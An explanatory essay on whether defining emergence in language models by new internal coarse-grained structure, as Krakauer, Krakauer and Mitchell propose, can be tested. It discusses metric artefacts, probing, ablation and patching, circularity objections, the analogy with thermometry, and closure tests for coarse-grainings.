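# Are internal-structure definitions of emergence in language models testable?

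## What it means to define emergence by internal structure

In physics and the study of complex systems, emergence means that a large collection of simple parts develops properties that need their own description, as when molecules form a fluid with a pressure. Since 2022, language model researchers have used the word more narrowly, for abilities that large models have and smaller ones lack. Some complexity scientists object. They would call an ability emergent only if the network has formed a new and simpler internal organisation that produces it. Researchers disagree about whether such a claim can be tested. The disagreement matters in practice because the people who build and oversee these models would like to know of a dangerous ability before a model displays it.

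### Language models and their insides

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary comes next. It uses a stack of layers, each of which transforms lists of numbers and passes the result on.

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterward. The largest version of GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model behind many early claims of emergence, has 175 billion of them. The activations, or internal activity, are the numbers the network computes afresh for each input. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps to lower the loss, which is high when the model gave little probability to the token that came next. Engineers usually save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training. A researcher can later run a checkpoint like a finished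 model to see what the network could do at that point and what its activations looked like.

### The behavioural definition and the quarrel over metrics

Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and computing power, and researchers can extend the curve from small models to large ones, but scores on particular tasks are less regular. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which models performed at chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it. They defined an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating the smaller models' performance. This is the behavioural definition of emergence, which uses only scores.

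One of Wei and colleagues' cases is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed it, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance, so scale had been enough. Wei and colleagues thought such thresholds could change, since better data, for instance, might give a smaller model the same ability.

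In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University objected that many of the jumps result from how researchers score answers. If an answer is five tokens long and only a perfect answer counts, a model that gets each token right 50%, then 80%, then 95% of the time will score about 3%, 33% and 77% (treating the tokens as independent), so steady progress looks like a sudden jump. On smoother measures, many of the supposedly emergent abilities improved gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains more generally that a pass-or-fail benchmark measures the probability that a continuous score Z exceeds a threshold τ, and that this probability can rise sharply even when Z rises slowly.

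Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They measured the loss on six of their tasks and found that it improved at model sizes where accuracy was still near chance. They thought this was at best a partial explanation, because accuracy also jumped on classification tasks, where no answer is partly correct, and because they could not use the loss curve to predict the size at which accuracy would rise.

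*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, finds that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others, since sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples and in internal representations. Some of this evidence comes from following one network through its training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. It shows that abrupt learning is real, but does not by itself show that every jump on their charts is. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous statistics of linguistic structure, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time during training. The paper infers a genuine reorganisation from this, though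 word length and vocabulary are only indirect signs of what happens inside a network.

Forecasters, meanwhile, applied the objection in practice. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), continuous measures based on likelihood have made five standard benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming, more than 80% predictable from runs that use 0.01% of the target computing power. Such results are awkward for the behavioural definition, largely regardless of who won the 2023 debate. If "emergent" includes "not predictable by extrapolation", an ability can stop being emergent because somebody found a better measure to extrapolate, even though the model has not changed.

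### The internal-structure definition

Barez and colleagues leave open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism inside. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) make that distinction part of the definition of emergence. David Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell study complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, and John Krakauer is a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University. Their paper circulated as a preprint in 2025 and, according to Mitchell's list of publications, has since appeared in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, volume 384, issue 2320, 2026.

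Krakauer and colleagues object that the language-model literature uses the word "emergence" without the part of the concept that made it useful. They cite *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of around a hundred papers by Leonardo Berti, Flavio Giorgi and Gjergji Kasneci, and they read most of those papers as equating emergence with an ability appearing discontinuously. In three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters gets 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion gets 8% and one with 175 billion gets 80%. Krakauer and colleagues hold that these figures do not yet bear on emergence, because they don't show what changed in the network.

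The paper proposes to reserve the term "emergence" for cases where a model performs a task and new coarse-grained representations have formed in the network responsible for that performance. A coarse-graining is a rule that groups many detailed states of a system into fewer summary states, which serve as the variables of a simpler description. These variables must explain or predict the model's behaviour at their own level while "screening off" the individual weights and activations beneath them.

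The paper illustrates screening off with a body of water. One can describe the water molecule by molecule, with a position and a momentum for each, or treat it as a continuous fluid and record only bulk quantities such as total mass and pressure. The equations of fluid dynamics predict the later values of those bulk quantities from their current values, without tracking any molecules. The bulk quantities screen off the molecules, which means that once they are known, molecular details add nothing to the prediction. Two bodies of water with the same bulk quantities will therefore flow alike for an engineer's purposes, even if their molecules are arranged differently. Physicists call such a self-sufficient higher-level account an effective theory. On this view, a language model has an emergent ability if somebody could write an effective theory of that ability in a handful of the model's internal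 variables, without referring to its billions of weights.

Krakauer and colleagues admit that science has no single accepted definition of emergence. They treat a predictive coarse-graining as the necessary minimum, and add five conditions, of which "at least some" should hold where the word applies:

- Scaling: adding more components of the same generic kind brings about a new internal organisation that has a short description.
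- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as water does when it freezes, and the new organisation has a new description.
- Compression: the model forms compressed internal representations and exploits them to gain accuracy or efficiency.
- Novel bases: new elementary building blocks appear, an internal "alphabet" in which the network encodes regularities.
- Generalisation: what the system acquired on one task also serves to solve different tasks.

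Only criticality involves a sudden change, and since the conditions are alternatives, an ability can qualify as emergent without one. Krakauer and colleagues say explicitly that emergence does not require discontinuity. Their definition and that of Wei and colleagues can therefore disagree in both directions. A network might reorganise itself gradually while its scores also rise gradually, which would be emergence for Krakauer and colleagues but not for Wei and colleagues. Krakauer and colleagues also give an example of the opposite case, a program that goes from useless to useful in a single step when its last control loop is added, which they do not consider emergent.

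The definition requires only "at least some" of its five conditions to hold, and the conditions concern different things. Scaling and criticality concern how an organisation comes about, compression and novel bases concern what it consists of, and generalisation is partly about behaviour. Two researchers could therefore apply the definition to the same model, rely on different conditions, and disagree without either having made a mistake.

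*From Approximation to Emergence* similarly calls a capability "mechanistically emergent" if a latent mechanism of a specified kind underlies it. It advises anyone who claims emergence to look for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

A definition of emergence in terms of screening off is too broad when applied to machines. Every well-engineered device screens off its own details, so a person can use a pocket calculator without tracking its electrons. But people seldom call a calculator's abilities emergent, because a designer put them there. Krakauer and colleagues address this by distinguishing two settings in which scientists speak of emergence.

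In physics and chemistry, complicated structure arises from simple, nearly identical components that follow simple rules. Quartz crystals produce a voltage under pressure once enough silicon and oxygen atoms have bonded in the right arrangement, and no designer, teacher or selection process aimed at that property. This is called "knowledge-out" emergence. Brains, economies, organisms and language models, by contrast, take in large amounts of structured information from a complex environment, and learning or evolution adjusts their components one by one. Emergence can also occur in this "knowledge-in" setting. Starlings evolved in a rich environment, but a flock's ability to steer around an obstacle follows from a few local rules about keeping apart, aligning and staying together, and we can describe the flock's motion without following each bird.

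The burden of proof is different in a knowledge-in system such as a language model, because an apparently new property might have been copied in from outside, which nobody suspects of a crystal. The training text contains many worked sums, translations and chess games, and a model with enough parameters might reproduce the outward behaviour piece by piece. Krakauer and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the model's internal degrees of freedom match every degree of freedom in the world the text describes. Such a model could be extremely capable without having any coarse-grained internal model. Since good scores are compatible with either piecemeal reproduction or a coarse-grained internal model, they hold that external behaviour cannot establish emergence in a knowledge-in system. Anyone claiming emergence has to name both the coarse-grained property and the microscopic mechanism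 it comes from. By that standard, Krakauer and colleagues judged the evidence for language models provocative but incomplete.

They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which uses coarse-grainings more broadly and economically across many problems. They regard emergent intelligence as unproven in language models. The dispute over testability arises even for single capabilities.

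### Three ways of looking inside

If behaviour is not enough to show emergence, researchers have to examine the network's internal structure. Most of the evidence about that structure comes from three techniques that Barez and colleagues describe.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal activity. To test whether a model registers that a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the researcher records the activity at some layer for thousands of sentences, labels each sentence singular or plural, and trains the probe to predict the label from the activity. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, that layer contains the information in a form the probe can extract, but the model may not use it. As the term is used here, a representation must be both present and used by the model, so a probe alone cannot establish one.

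Ablation means removing a component, in practice by replacing its activity with a neutral reference value, such as an average, and letting the rest of the computation proceed. Barez and colleagues score a component's necessity as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before it. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly before ablation and 8% after, the necessity score is 0.9. Overwriting everything except the component tests whether it is sufficient. Almost any damage can lower performance, so the survey recommends comparing the result with the ablation of randomly chosen components of the same size, and checking whether unrelated abilities also suffer.

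Patching copies activity from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model gives the answer "Rome" a probability of 0.90 after a question about Italy's capital and 0.02 after the same question about France. A researcher reruns the question about France, but replaces one component's activity with its activity from the Italy run. If the probability of "Rome" rises to 0.68, the patch has recovered 0.66 of the 0.88 difference, or three quarters. The component evidently carries information about which country is in question, and later layers use it. The recovered fraction can exceed one or fall below zero, and it becomes unstable when the two runs barely differ, but patching provides better evidence than probing about whether the model uses the information.

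Ablation and patching are interventions usually carried out on a finished model. As Barez and colleagues point out, an ablation can show that a component is necessary at one checkpoint without showing that the ability arose because the component formed. Krakauer and colleagues' definition requires more than necessity, since a necessary component may be no simpler than the behaviour it supports. The proposed variable must also screen off the details beneath it, so that they make no further difference to the behaviour once the variable is fixed. To test this, one would have to alter the detailed activity while holding the variable constant, and find the behaviour unchanged. Showing that the variable is new requires separate evidence, from an earlier checkpoint or a smaller model that lacks it.

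### The question of refutation

An attribution is the claim that a particular ability of a particular model is emergent under a given definition. Under the behavioural definition, an attribution can fail if the ability is found in models that were supposed to lack it. For example, Wei and colleagues listed the benefit of fine-tuning on instructions (further training on tasks phrased as requests) as emergent at about 100 billion parameters, because the same fine-tuning had made models with 8 billion or fewer parameters worse. They added that another group had shortly afterwards obtained the behaviour in smaller models with a different architecture. If the attribution is read as a claim about language models in general, that result contradicts it.

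The internal-structure definition has no such readily available counterexample. Suppose a researcher reports that a model's skill at addition is emergent and offers a set of internal variables as proof. A colleague who finds different variables has not refuted the report, because there may be more than one way to describe the network. A colleague who finds nothing in another model may have searched badly or used the wrong one of the five conditions. But if the claim is to mean more than that the model can do addition, some result has to count against it. What observation could show that such a claim is wrong?

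## The argument that the definition is circular

Sceptics answer that no observation could test such a definition, a suspicion older than language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, attacked the usual definition of emergence in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He argued that if behaviour is emergent whenever it arises from the interaction of many low-level elements, then everything larger than a quark is emergent, so calling a market crash emergent does no more to explain it than saying it isn't a quark. When a reader suggested superconductivity and ferromagnetism as perfect examples of emergence, Yudkowsky agreed but added that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were too. *Is Emergence Magic?*, an essay that recalls this exchange, objects that he attacked weak versions of the idea and did not engage with its leading proponents.

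The same objection applies to some writing about AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an explainer, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (not the survey of that name by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci), which says that deep learning "inherently involves emergence" because a network's internal properties are hard to predict from its individual parameters. By that standard, every ability of every network is emergent. Krakauer and colleagues also require new coarse-grained variables that produce the ability. Sceptics doubt that this requirement excludes anything in practice.

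### Three complaints about opium

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a medical student why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that opium has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep, and they applaud. People who compare emergence with the dormitive virtue usually have one of three complaints, and often don't distinguish between them.

Critics can call the student's answer circular because he knows of opium's "dormitive virtue" only through the sleep he is supposed to explain. They can call it a redescription because "has a dormitive virtue" implies nothing beyond "puts people to sleep", so it adds no new prediction. A claim is unfalsifiable if no finding could count against it. That complaint doesn't apply to the student's answer, which would be wrong if opium kept people awake.

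A claim can deserve one of these complaints without the others. Gregor Mendel knew his hereditary factors only through the pea plant traits they were meant to explain, which looks circular, yet he could predict the proportions of traits in new crosses. No observation will ever disprove the claim that language models will one day surprise us, but that claim is not circular and does not just rename something.

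Chemists improved on the student's answer in the early nineteenth century by isolating morphine from opium. They could weigh it and recognise it by its chemical reactions without putting anyone to sleep. They could also predict that opium would lose most of its effect once they had removed the morphine. The student had still been right that the cause lay in the drug and not, for example, in the patient's expectations. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* defends the word "emergent" in a similar way. Calling consciousness an emergent phenomenon conveys more than calling it a phenomenon, because the word implies that smaller entities without the property produce it by interacting. This adds only a little information, and a contributor to *Seq Rerun The Futility of Emergence*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's post, recalls having described such statements about the brain as "correct, but unhelpful".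 The internal-structure definition does better only if researchers can identify a structure in the network independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain, as chemists did with morphine.

### The argument in numbered steps

The sceptical argument can be set out as follows:

1. An ability is emergent only if a new representation in the network produces it.
2. Researchers find representations by searching for whatever produces the ability.
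3. Any network that has an ability contains something that produces it.
4. Therefore every ability qualifies as emergent, and the label says nothing.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises as stated, because premise 1 gives only a necessary condition for emergence, and an ability can meet that condition without being emergent. Krakauer and colleagues describe their minimum as necessary but not sufficient. A sceptic can reply that they treat it as sufficient in practice, since they call one case an emergent capability based on a new internal structure and an improved score. Premise 1 can therefore be changed to read "if and only if".

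The argument then depends on the word "something" in premise 3. The premise is true if any cause counts, because every working network contains a cause of its outputs, if only the complete set of its weights. But premise 1 requires a representation, and the definition requires it to be new, coarser than the weights and able to screen them off. Premise 3 doesn't establish that a network contains one. A network that stored the answers to all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers separately would add perfectly without any internal variable for carrying a digit, so its skill would not be emergent. Real networks may be closer to this than we would guess from their scores. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who found that faithful descriptions of their model's mechanisms apparently required "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", even in simple contexts. Krakauer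 and colleagues also take seriously a claim that Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from a board game, relies more on a "bag of heuristics" than on a compact model of the board.

The sceptic can reply that a researcher with enough freedom to choose the coarse-graining afterwards might turn any cause into a simple-looking representation. There are proofs that sufficiently flexible translations can map any algorithm onto a network. If nothing restricts the choice of coarse-graining, "something that produces the ability" and "a representation that produces the ability" mean the same thing, and the definition is circular. The circularity argument therefore works against unrestricted searches for structure, but fails where researchers accept restrictions in advance.

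Premise 2 is a fair description of common practice. Researchers use ablation and patching to pick out components by their effect on the ability under study, and citing that same effect as proof of an internal structure is circular. But researchers can find a hypothesis in one way and test it in another. Cosma Shalizi writes in his notes on *Emergent Properties* that scientists typically invent a micro-level theory to explain something they have already observed at the macro level. Physicists knew the gas laws before they had the molecular theory of gases, and that is no reason to reject the theory. Researchers can test a proposed structure independently if it has consequences for cases that played no part in the search.

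*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of such a case. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor", and a single neuron drives the choice. In the training text every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron might respond to the profession, which would make the translation biased, or to the gender. Both readings fit everything the researcher used to find the neuron, but a sentence about a man who is not a doctor can distinguish them. If the neuron responds there too, the profession reading is wrong, even though the researcher found the neuron by looking for what produced the behaviour.

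Premise 2 also has exceptions, because some researchers measure structure without looking for a particular ability. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) compared the weights of image-recognition networks trained on different collections of photographs. Individual neurons in two such networks don't correspond, so Guth and Ménard first rotated one network's internal activity to match the other's as closely as possible, then compared the directions in which the weights varied most. The patterns in the networks' small spatial filters were nearly the same across datasets and layers. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) similarly computes an exponent from each layer's weights and reports that the exponent tracks grokking, in which a network that has already memorised its training examples learns much later to handle new ones.

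These measurements avoid the circularity but do not show which ability a structure supports, though they can rule out some answers. Guth and Ménard found the same filter patterns, slightly distorted, in a network trained on photographs with random labels. Such a network can memorise its examples but has no rule to learn that would carry over to new photographs. The appearance of these patterns is therefore not enough to explain the recognition of new photographs.

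### Testing a definition and testing an attribution

Defenders of the internal-structure definition can also reply that the claim that something meets a definition should be falsifiable, but the definition itself need not be. A definition is a decision about how to use a word, so it can be useful or useless but not true or false. When the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet" in 2006, no observation could have refuted the new definition, but observations could show that Pluto did not meet it.

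The claim that a particular skill is emergent can be tested, as the claim about Pluto can. Suppose a researcher holds that a model's skill at addition is emergent because three named variables in its middle layers produce it. The claim is false if altering those variables leaves the sums unchanged, if the variables were already doing the same job in a smaller model that could not add, or if the model's detailed activity still affects the answers when the variables are held fixed. But the researcher has to name the variables. A claim that the skill is emergent because of some unspecified internal structure is compatible with all of these findings, since the structure could always be elsewhere.

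Researchers can also test general claims that use the definition, such as the claim that abilities with the required structure transfer better to new tasks than abilities without it. One team could sort a few dozen abilities by their internal structure without seeing any transfer scores, and another could measure how well each ability transfers to unfamiliar problems. If the two groups of abilities transferred equally well, the claim would be false. That result would not refute the definition, but it would leave less reason to use it. Because generalisation is itself one of the five conditions for emergence, the first team would have to sort the abilities using only the other conditions. Otherwise, the claim would be true by definition.

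Krakauer and colleagues do not report a comparison of this kind. They also concede that nobody has a theory of which tasks a model can master just by getting larger and which require a qualitative change inside it. This gives some force to the complaint that the definition is only a redescription. Until someone proposes a general claim and tests it, a user of the model can infer little from the label "emergent" beyond what the named variables already imply.

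### Cases the authors accept and reject

Krakauer and colleagues reject some proposed cases of emergence, which they could not do if every ability qualified under the definition. One is double descent, in which a growing model's loss on unseen data falls, rises as the model overfits, and then falls again. Other researchers had proposed it as an example because it breaks a steady scaling trend. Krakauer and colleagues answer that linear and polynomial regression show the same pattern under suitable conditions, and that it depends on how one measures or penalises complexity and on how well the samples represent the variation in the test data. They conclude that double descent is not evidence for emergence.

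Double descent can be real and abrupt and still fail the definition. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) treats it, in a linear model, as a saddle-node bifurcation, a standard mathematical form of abrupt change that belongs to a different class from the transition in grokking. Double descent fails the definition because it can occur in ordinary regression, which has no inner layers where a new organisation could form.

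The next case has the same outward pattern, but Krakauer and colleagues reach the opposite verdict. They cite a later result by Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard, unpublished at the time, about neural networks training on a given task. At the peak of the double descent curve, the covariance spectrum of the weights changed from exponential to scale-free. The spectrum lists how much the weights vary along each direction, from most to least. In an exponential spectrum that halves at each step, the tenth direction has 1/512 of the variation of the first. In a simple scale-free spectrum, where the k-th direction has 1/k of the variation of the first, the tenth has 1/10, so many more directions matter. Krakauer and colleagues interpret this change as a phase transition to a new form of representation, associated with better performance, and call it an emergent capability. The result concerns a convolutional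 network, a type used mostly for images, and not a language model.

The verdict goes further than the evidence they describe. Their definition requires the new structure to be responsible for the performance, but Guth and Ménard showed only that the two changed together. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) found that the spectrum of the weights did not change under plain gradient descent with small constant steps. Adaptive methods, which adjust the steps during training, produced heavy-tailed spectra and lower test error. Their experiments nevertheless ruled out a causal relationship between heavy-tailed weights and good generalisation.

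A scale-free spectrum can also come from the input data. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) notes that in random-feature models, whose inner weights are never trained, the internal activity inherits a power-law spectrum from the input. This concerns the spectrum of activity, not weights, and inheritance alone would not obviously explain a change at one particular model size when the data stay the same. But an experiment on mice suggests a way to check for inheritance. Neuroscientists showed the mice images without the usual spatial correlations, and a power-law spectrum persisted in the visual cortex, so the animals' brains had not simply copied it from the images. If the corresponding experiment made an artificial network's spectrum collapse, the case for a learned reorganisation would be weaker.

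Krakauer and colleagues are more cautious about syntax, which they describe as a candidate for emergence. In a 2023 study by Angelica Chen and colleagues, a language model's loss dropped sharply as the model acquired an internal syntactic structure. The structure seems to allow a simpler description, which Krakauer and colleagues liken to the few rules that describe a flock of birds.

Krakauer and colleagues also exclude engineered calculators, although a calculator contains many efficient mechanisms, such as CORDIC, which computes trigonometric functions using little more than additions and shifts. Unlike double descent, a calculator passes the structural test and is excluded only because it was designed.

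These verdicts answer the objection that every ability qualifies, but the calculator shows that internal structure does not decide every case. If an engineer typed a trained network's weights into a blank network by hand, the two would be identical inside. Inspecting them could not justify different verdicts, even though one network's ability would have come from learning and the other's from design.

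### Where the wording is too loose

The difficulty about origins also arises for language models. Krakauer and colleagues write that if extensive training is "programming" a global property, we would hardly describe the behaviour as emergent. They suggest that training on language may have programmed models in this way, but don't explain how to tell whether it has. If every ability that results from training counts as programmed, no ability of a language model is emergent, and neither are several of their own examples that result from learning or evolution, such as receptive fields in vision. If "programmed" means that the model reproduces a behaviour piece by piece without a coarse-grained model, the suggestion is testable, but it only repeats the requirement that coarse-grained variables be present. They add that claims of emergence are weaker the more information about the world is found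 in language itself, and admit that they have no definitive evidence on how much is.

The paper is also loose about what emergence requires, which is a more serious problem. In most of the paper, any claim of emergence requires at least a predictive coarse-graining. In the conclusions, Krakauer and colleagues also reserve the word for cases that meet "one or more" of the five conditions. Suppose a model that learned to solve chess puzzles also becomes better at planning delivery routes, and nobody knows why. It meets the condition of generalisation, so its ability is emergent under the "one or more" wording. Nobody has yet shown that the ability meets the minimum requirement of a predictive coarse-graining, and Krakauer and colleagues deny that behaviour can settle the matter in a trained system.

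An advocate who can switch between these wordings never has to withdraw a claim of emergence, because they can appeal to another condition whenever the search for internal variables fails, so the complaint of unfalsifiability is justified here. The natural repair is to require the coarse-grained variables in every case, plus at least one of the other conditions. A claim of emergence can then fail, though compression adds little as an extra condition because it almost restates the requirement for coarse-grained variables.

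### The comparison with the scaling hypothesis

Philosophers have brought a similar charge against another claim about emergence. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak and a strong version of the idea that more computing power makes models more able. The weak version is that a model's loss on unseen data follows a power law, falling as the computing power used for training increases. In early measurements, the exponent was between −0.07 and −0.35, so ten times the computing power reduced the loss by about 15% to 55%. The weak version would be false if the loss stopped falling as developers used more computing power.

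The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider it unfalsifiable because it specifies neither which abilities will emerge nor when. If no new ability appears in this year's model, a proponent can still expect one in a larger model. They attribute the problem to the behavioural definition, which makes unpredictability part of what "emergent" means and so discourages the exact forecasts that could fail. They contrast this with cognitive science, where researchers start from abilities that people are known to have and disagree about what produces them, and both sides could turn out to be wrong.

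The internal-structure definition is closer to cognitive science in this respect. An attribution concerns an ability that a particular model already has, so the ability and the model are specified, and the definition does not require surprise. A careless attribution leaves the structure unspecified. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, experimental design and analysis before they collect results. For an attribution, that would mean publishing the proposed variables, the planned interventions and the result that would count as failure.

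### Does the definition depend on behaviour after all?

A deeper form of the circularity complaint is that nobody can identify an internal structure as the basis of an ability without using behaviour to define the ability. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue along these lines about beliefs, desires and intentions. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has beliefs might train a probe to separate true statements from false ones. But the probe could just as well have picked up whether experts generally believe a statement. Even a state that tracks truth might be acceptance rather than belief, as when a lawyer takes a client's innocence for granted during the trial. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the practical stakes and the evidence and watching what the person does. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes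 can make so fine a distinction.

They draw on a 2017 neuroscience article whose lead author, John Krakauer, later became one of the three proponents of the internal-structure definition. It argues that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. It also describes research on electric fish, which locate objects in the dark with their own electric fields. Experimenters had stimulated the fish's whole body at once. Observations of fish catching prey showed that such broad signals mainly served communication, while prey produced narrow ones. When the experimenters used narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2025) raises the related concern that benchmarks for language models keep multiplying while explanations of the models' behaviour are lacking.

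So the definition does depend on behaviour. That makes it viciously circular only if the structure cannot correct the description of behaviour that the search started from. In the fish case, the experimenters used behaviour to decide what to look for, and by finding the filter they learned something new about the animal.

The history of temperature shows how far such correction can go. To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, an experimenter must already know the temperature, which seems to require a thermometer already known to be accurate. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how physicists solved this problem. They first built instruments that agreed with sensations of hot and cold in plain cases, then trusted the instruments when the two disagreed. For example, lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in ice and cold to one that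 has been in hot water, but a thermometer gives a single reading.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers without assuming that any was right. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass diverged at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to redefine temperature, and he and James Joule used the new definition to correct the air thermometer.

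Internal criteria could correct behavioural ones in a similar way. Suppose a model passes an addition test, and researchers find that it recalls small sums from memory but works out large ones by carrying digits. They could predict that damaging the carrying mechanism would impair the large sums but not the small ones. If it did, they would have reason to distinguish two abilities that the test had counted as one, so the test would not have determined their conclusion even though they started from it.

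Rushing and Gomez-Lavin remark that things were hot or cold before anyone had a thermometer, so a lack of good instruments does not prove that models have nothing to measure. But Regnault had instruments that agreed with one another, which researchers studying neural networks often lack. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activity using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Using text formatted as chat, researchers had linked one such feature to a model's refusals, but Lee and colleagues report that it failed to carry over to ordinary web text. They rate four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictive power, and find that none meets all three standards. Probing, the only one they rate as reproducible without reservation, gets a "maybe" on the other two.

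## How a coarse-graining is chosen, and why choosing it afterwards matters

A coarse-graining is a many-to-one map, and such maps are easy to construct. Sorting a language model's activations by whether the third decimal digit of some neuron's value is odd would be a coarse-graining, though a useless one. The circularity argument depends on a free choice of map, so it matters whether anything besides the behaviour makes one map better than another.

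### A test that most groupings fail

Krakauer and colleagues require summary variables that screen off the details beneath them. For simple random systems, mathematicians have an exact version of this requirement, called lumpability. Take a system that moves between a finite number of states, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one (a Markov chain). Write p(i, k) for the probability that state i is followed by state k, and p(i, B) for the sum of p(i, k) over all the states k in a group B. A grouping is lumpable, or closed, if

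p(i, B) = p(j, B) for every group B and any two states i and j that share a group.

The groups then have well-defined transition probabilities of their own, so someone who knows only the current group can predict the next group as well as someone who knows the exact state. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) expresses the same condition as a requirement that letting the detailed system take a step and then grouping the result gives the same outcome as grouping first and then letting the summary system take a step.

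The following chain has four states. The last two columns add up the probabilities of moving into two possible groups.

| From state | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to {1, 2} | to {1, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Grouping the states as {1, 2} and {3, 4} is closed. From state 1 or state 2, the system stays in the first group with probability 0.8 and leaves with probability 0.2. From state 3 or state 4, it moves to the first group with probability 0.3 and stays in the second with probability 0.7. Grouping them as {1, 3} and {2, 4} is not closed, because the system stays in the first group with probability 0.7 from state 1 but only 0.4 from state 3. Predicting the next group therefore requires knowing which of the two states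 the system is in.

Four states can be grouped in 15 ways. Two of these are trivial because they either keep all the states separate or put them all together. Of the other 13, only the grouping into {1, 2} and {3, 4} is closed. A researcher who claimed that any of the remaining 12 was closed would be wrong, however well that grouping suited their theory.

Activations in real networks are continuous, and the researcher must decide what counts as a step. In a language model, a step could be the move from one layer to the next or from one token to the next. Closure will also hold only approximately, so Liu and Zhang measure the largest mismatch between the two routes and call a coarse-graining approximately closed if the mismatch is below a tolerance set beforehand. Otherwise, a researcher could fit the tolerance to the result. For example, if a researcher assigns the group {1, 3} an average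 probability of 0.55 of staying put, the prediction is off by 0.15 for each of its two states, and the errors for the other group are slightly smaller. Someone who chose a tolerance of 0.2 after seeing these numbers could declare the failed grouping approximately closed.

### Groupings that pass too easily

Putting every state into one group always passes the closure test. With all four states in one group, the system will be in that group at the next step with probability 1, so the grouping is closed. The same holds for any system, including one with no structure. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, mention this single trivial "macrostate" as a way of making predictions that are always correct but capture nothing important.

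Liu and Zhang use category theory, the mathematics of structures and the mappings between them, to compare existing definitions of emergence. They object that several earlier accounts require only that the two levels be consistent, a condition that degenerate coarse-grainings also meet, such as the one that collapses all states into one. Their own definition also requires the coarse-graining to improve some specified property of the description, belong to a class that the researcher admits, and be more than a change of names. These additions do not automatically exclude the collapse into one state, which is more than a change of names and could improve a badly chosen property. Liu and Zhang acknowledge this and leave each science to exclude such cases by stating which information a coarse-graining must preserve.

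Less obvious degenerate cases turn up in actual searches. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for closed coarse-grainings of cellular automata. The simplest cellular automata are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced every block of N cells with one summary cell. They then looked for a simpler rule that, run for one step on the summary cells, would always give exactly the same result as running the original rule for N steps and then summarising.

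They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules, including some whose behaviour looks random. One of the 240 is a crude model of traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. With blocks of two cells, the summary states are "no car", "one car" and "two cars", which roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam. The simpler rule correctly predicts how these regions move without tracking individual cars.

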